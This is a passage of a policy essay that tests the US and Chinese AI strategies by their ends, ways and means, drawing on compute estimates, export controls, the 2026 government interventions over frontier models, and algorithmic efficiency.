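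AI purchasing remains a concern across the federal government. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. GAO asked the Defense Department and three other agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases systematically and share them. All four agreed, but GAO still lists its recommendation to the Defense Department as open.

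These findings concern American agencies, mostly one department, so they are a poor guide to other governments. Outside the United States, the European Court of Auditors published a report on the EU's AI ambitions in 2024. A completed recommendation shows only that officials did what was recommended. For instance, the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* credits the administration with progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations but notes that tangible delivery in areas such as infrastructure and energy is still under way.

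### Whether the instruments caused the result

Suppose that after three years the average wait for X-ray results has fallen from ten days to seven in the hospitals that installed the software. A researcher who coded the strategy's text could show that the government had linked the software to shorter waits, and an auditor could show that the ministry had spent the $90 million on grants, but neither finding would show that the software shortened the wait.

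Measuring the software's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. If waits fell by three days at hospitals with the software, and from ten days to eight at similar hospitals without it over the same period, the software accounts for about one day of the improvement. This estimate assumes that waits in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It may be too high if the best-run hospitals applied for grants first, since their waits might have fallen faster anyway.

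The ministry could reduce this problem by drawing lots to decide which hospitals receive the software first. It would have to decide this before paying out the grants, so the plan for comparison belongs in the table beside the budget. A lottery would not work for a goal such as national AI leadership. An analyst can compare the country with others, but countries differ in far more than their AI strategies.

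## The American and Chinese AI strategies put to the test

The American and Chinese governments have both stated in writing that they want to lead the world in AI. American policy relies mainly on private companies and on a plan the White House published in July 2025. Chinese policy relies on a series of state plans with target dates. Sorting either policy into ends, ways, means and risk is an interpretation, as is any verdict in this section that is not attributed to a named analyst.

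### The American end and its rivals

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It also answers Yarger's question, "in order to do what?", by claiming that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Dominance is therefore partly a way to reach prosperity and security. This claim is also the plan's theory of success, but the introduction offers no argument for it. The plan compares the contest to the space race, in which anyone could see when astronauts had landed on the moon, but its introduction gives no date or measure for winning at AI.

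The ways fall under three pillars, which contain 30 groups of recommended actions. The innovation pillar covers lighter regulation, freely available models and faster adoption. The infrastructure pillar covers building permits, the electricity grid and chip factories. The international diplomacy and security pillar covers exporting American AI to allies and enforcing export controls on advanced chips more strictly. Many of the actions have a named lead agency, which is a strength, but the funding is harder to trace. For AI skills, for example, the White House told agencies to prioritize AI within existing education and training funds but did not set an amount. An analyst would have to mark that cell "not stated" and check the agencies' budgets.

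Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, credit the plan with outlining a wide range of short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages. Writing for RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, they argue that it is still not a comprehensive national strategy, because a plan centred on the technology does not fully deal with what AI may do to business, government, education and the armed forces. They offer six model strategies to choose among, and some "no-regret" steps that would make sense under any of them. Mahmood (2026) makes a similar appeal in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the Trump administration. The criticism is fair, but the White House had described the plan's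 objective more narrowly, as setting out policy recommendations that the administration could deliver.

Analysts also disagree about what the end should be. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) says that national security circles picture a sprint to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It argues that the United States is training for the wrong race and should prepare for a marathon of diffusion, or spreading AI through the economy. The Action Plan already makes part of this case, stating that the bottleneck is often slow adoption in large organisations, especially in fields such as health care, rather than a shortage of models.

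Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen propose a third end in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They favour restraint, a grand strategy that avoids distant military commitments and concentrates on economic strength at home. On this view, a Chinese lead in some area of AI matters only if it is large enough to threaten American security. Lonergan and Jensen still want the United States to strive for leadership, and they praise the Action Plan's approach to regulation and infrastructure. They differ from the plan mainly on how much losing to China would matter.

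The value of a resource depends on which of these ends the government pursues, so nobody can tell whether American means are sufficient without first choosing among them. A government sprinting towards general AI would want the best chips in the few laboratories able to train the strongest models. A government seeking diffusion might do better to spend on training nurses and testing software, because a hospital needs only a good enough model. If the end is restraint, reliable access to foreign chip factories and minerals could be worth more than a wider lead over China.

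### Private money and public research

Most of the American means belong to companies. CSIS puts 2025 investment in AI infrastructure at $100 billion for Amazon, $85 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta, a total of $257 billion. Lonergan and Jensen note that such sums far exceed the national security budgets of the vast majority of states. The government largely removes obstacles, for instance by speeding up permits. For academics and start-ups, which cannot afford long contracts for large amounts of compute, the Action Plan recommends a better-functioning market in computing time and a shared national research resource.

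The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes an exercise in which Harvard students debated whether this approach is enough to protect national security. The organisers called the approach "privatized acceleration", which is a good name for the "way" in Lykke's model. It has an advantage in feasibility because companies are already investing and taxpayers do not have to supply most of the money. But companies invest where they expect a return, so the approach suits data centres better than safety research or services for poor districts.

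Universities train many of the people those companies hire. Lonergan and Jensen argue that threats to research and higher education, along with restrictive trade and immigration policies, undermine the effort to build American AI power. For example, the administration's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by more than half, although the Action Plan gives the agency a role in the shared computing resource and in AI training. Congress kept most of the foundation's funding.

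The criticism identifies a real inconsistency between ends and means, but Lonergan and Jensen do not estimate how much the research cuts will reduce capability. The damage would come slowly, because someone who never starts a doctorate would not have joined a laboratory for several years. Research cuts are therefore a larger risk in a long competition than in one that ends by 2030.

### How American methods changed in 2026

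The Action Plan called for a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities, and the administration began to intervene.

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, partly on the basis of classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order stated that nothing in the section on the framework authorised a mandatory licensing system.

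Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, which removed both from public access. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad release in July.

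Adam Conner recounts these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The centre is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of the president, but others noticed the same change. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Analysts at RANE, a commercial risk-intelligence firm, warn in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

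Conner goes too far in calling the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order. The order says only that its own section on frontier models does not authorise licensing, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers. The controls conflict much more clearly with the Action Plan's promise of light regulation, though that plan also included evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

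In Lykke's terms, the government kept the end of dominance but gave more weight to a second end, keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. It then took a way it had mainly used to limit China's resources and applied it to an American company. Changing course after learning what a model can do may be sensible, but outsiders can't judge whether the change was acceptable because they lack the information to compare the security gained with the harm from withdrawing the models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, points out that the administration had not released the framework. It was unclear which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Foreign access matters to the Action Plan's third pillar because allies who have seen an American model withdrawn for nineteen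 days have a reason to keep an alternative.

### China's dated targets

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Under the plan, China should keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technology by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also set a minimum size for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, and 1 trillion by 2030.

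These targets are easier to check than "dominance", but meeting the easily checked part would not necessarily achieve the end. Chinese companies could pass 1 trillion yuan by selling second-best products to a very large home market, without making China the main centre of innovation.

In August 2025 the State Council added a policy called "AI Plus", which aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for the use of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, is responsible for coordinating the work. The weakness is that the policy does not explain how to calculate these percentages. An official could report a figure close to 90 per cent by counting every new phone with a built-in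 assistant, even if factories had changed very little.

In its October 2025 recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), the Communist Party's Central Committee called for carrying out AI Plus in full and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, including chips. Chinese-made chips illustrate Yarger's problem with levels, because they are an end for the officials in charge of the semiconductor industry but a means in the 2017 plan.

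*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry also wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by that year, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. The article comes from a small trade site, so its figures need checking against the ministry's own documents. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. If the target refers to the number format that developers commonly use for training, it equals the capacity of nearly ten million Nvidia H100 chips. The target would be much easier to reach if it refers to a less demanding format.

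### Counting China's chips

The best public evidence on Chinese compute comes partly from satellite photographs. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a campus in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and used the units' size to estimate that the computers in four buildings could draw 286 megawatts. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would have been available when each building opened.

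Cottier and Bye concluded that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were in operation at the Horinger campus. Since a 910C performs about 76 per cent as well as an H100, they estimated the campus's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Because each step of the Horinger estimate rests on assumptions, they give a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is about an eighth of their figure for Colossus 2.

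Huawei's sales of its 910C chip also indicate the scale of the national shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the company had sold 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026. Together in one place, they would provide about 690,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 60 per cent of Colossus 2.

Other measures of the gap give very different answers. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked data centres building by building and found that China had over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 in the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip.

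| What is compared | United States | China | China as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data-centre power (Everlyn and colleagues) | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | At least 43% |
| One very large AI data centre (Cottier and Bye) | About 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 81,000 H100-equivalents | About 7% |
| Compute produced by the leading chip designer (Somala and Bye) | Nvidia | Huawei | About 4% |

All three figures are imperfect measures of the national gap. The first includes data centres that do no AI work, and the second covers only one site in each country. The third leaves out other chipmakers, and Nvidia sells to customers around the world. Still, the order of the rows is consistent with China having plenty of power and too few good chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) likewise describes electricity as China's strong point. Shilov (2026)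 reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei could not meet demand even at home in September.

Chinese developers can already run good models on the chips they have. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, told customers in December that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. In a two-hour sample reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), a typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer, and text then arrived at about 138 tokens (short pieces of words) per second. The conditions were favourable because the system had already stored most of the text it needed to process. The figures also concern running a finished model, not training a new one.

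China's means therefore fit AI Plus better than they fit the 2030 leadership goal. Adoption requires chips that can serve many users, and ByteDance's Doubao chatbot already has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Leadership is more likely to require large training runs and many experiments, which the chip shortage hinders more. The main risk to the 2030 goal is that domestic chip production will not grow fast enough. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia.

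### When one country's ways change the other's means

The test has so far treated each country's resources as given, which invites the earlier complaint that Lykke left out the opponent. Epoch AI's researchers attribute much of Huawei's lag to American export controls. Those controls, one of the American "ways", therefore help to determine China's "means".

China can do the same in return. It controls 98 per cent of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes 90 per cent of rare earth minerals, as CSIS notes. Beijing imposed export controls on critical minerals during a trade dispute and then withdrew them. It could impose them again, so the American plan to build more data centres depends partly on China choosing not to.

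Export controls also encourage China to develop its own chips. If Chinese companies cannot count on buying Nvidia's chips, they have a stronger reason to buy Huawei's, and those sales fund improvements. Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where they could get a licence. The United States would then gain a larger lead in the short term but lose some leverage later. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the American end, which is disputed. A delay of a few years could decide a sprint, but in a marathon China's new chip industry might matter more.

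Chinese laboratories have had other sources of compute and knowledge. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres outside China, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to block all three. An inventory of chips in China would not have included the last two, though both contributed to Chinese capability.

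### Companies with ends of their own

Neither government owns most of the compute it counts on, so it cannot command that compute as a general commands a division. The difference showed in late 2026, when leading American developers discussed limiting their own progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Each laboratory would commit not to pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

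In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with data on the company's own models. He saw drawbacks in the proposed measure but wanted to work on shared measures, because he thinks AI must not improve itself without human oversight. The White House was describing a race that America had to win, while two of the companies in it were working out when to slow down. They may well be right, but an analyst who counts all of their compute as a national resource for winning the race is assuming that the companies share the government's end.

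China's government has more power over its companies, but it still faces this problem. TechNode reports that DeepSeek's published software for running models supports Nvidia's chips as well as Huawei's. Supporting both makes sense for a developer that wants its software to be widely used, but it does less to advance the state's goal of relying on Chinese chips.

### The same chips, more capability

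Unlike a litre of fuel, which moves a given tank about as far this year as last, the same number of computing operations yields more capability as training methods improve. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that such algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. The same day, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many had taken far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

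The Horinger campus has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, but it could in principle supply enough operations to train one of these models within a few months. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the campus's 81,000 H100-equivalents ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ in 36 days. At 20 per cent, they would need about 72 days.

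The calculation assumes that all the chips could work on one job and that Huawei's hardware is reliable enough. A Chinese laboratory would also need training methods as efficient as Anthropic's, which are not public. Finding such methods takes many experiments, which also use compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the chip shortage still matters even if China has enough chips for a single training run.

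How much algorithmic progress helps the country with fewer chips depends on its end. If training became twice as efficient in both countries, Colossus 2 would still have 14 times the capacity of Horinger, so the gain would not help a government that wants to be ahead. But Horinger could train a given model in five weeks instead of ten, which would bring a government that mainly wants useful AI in its factories and hospitals much closer to having it.
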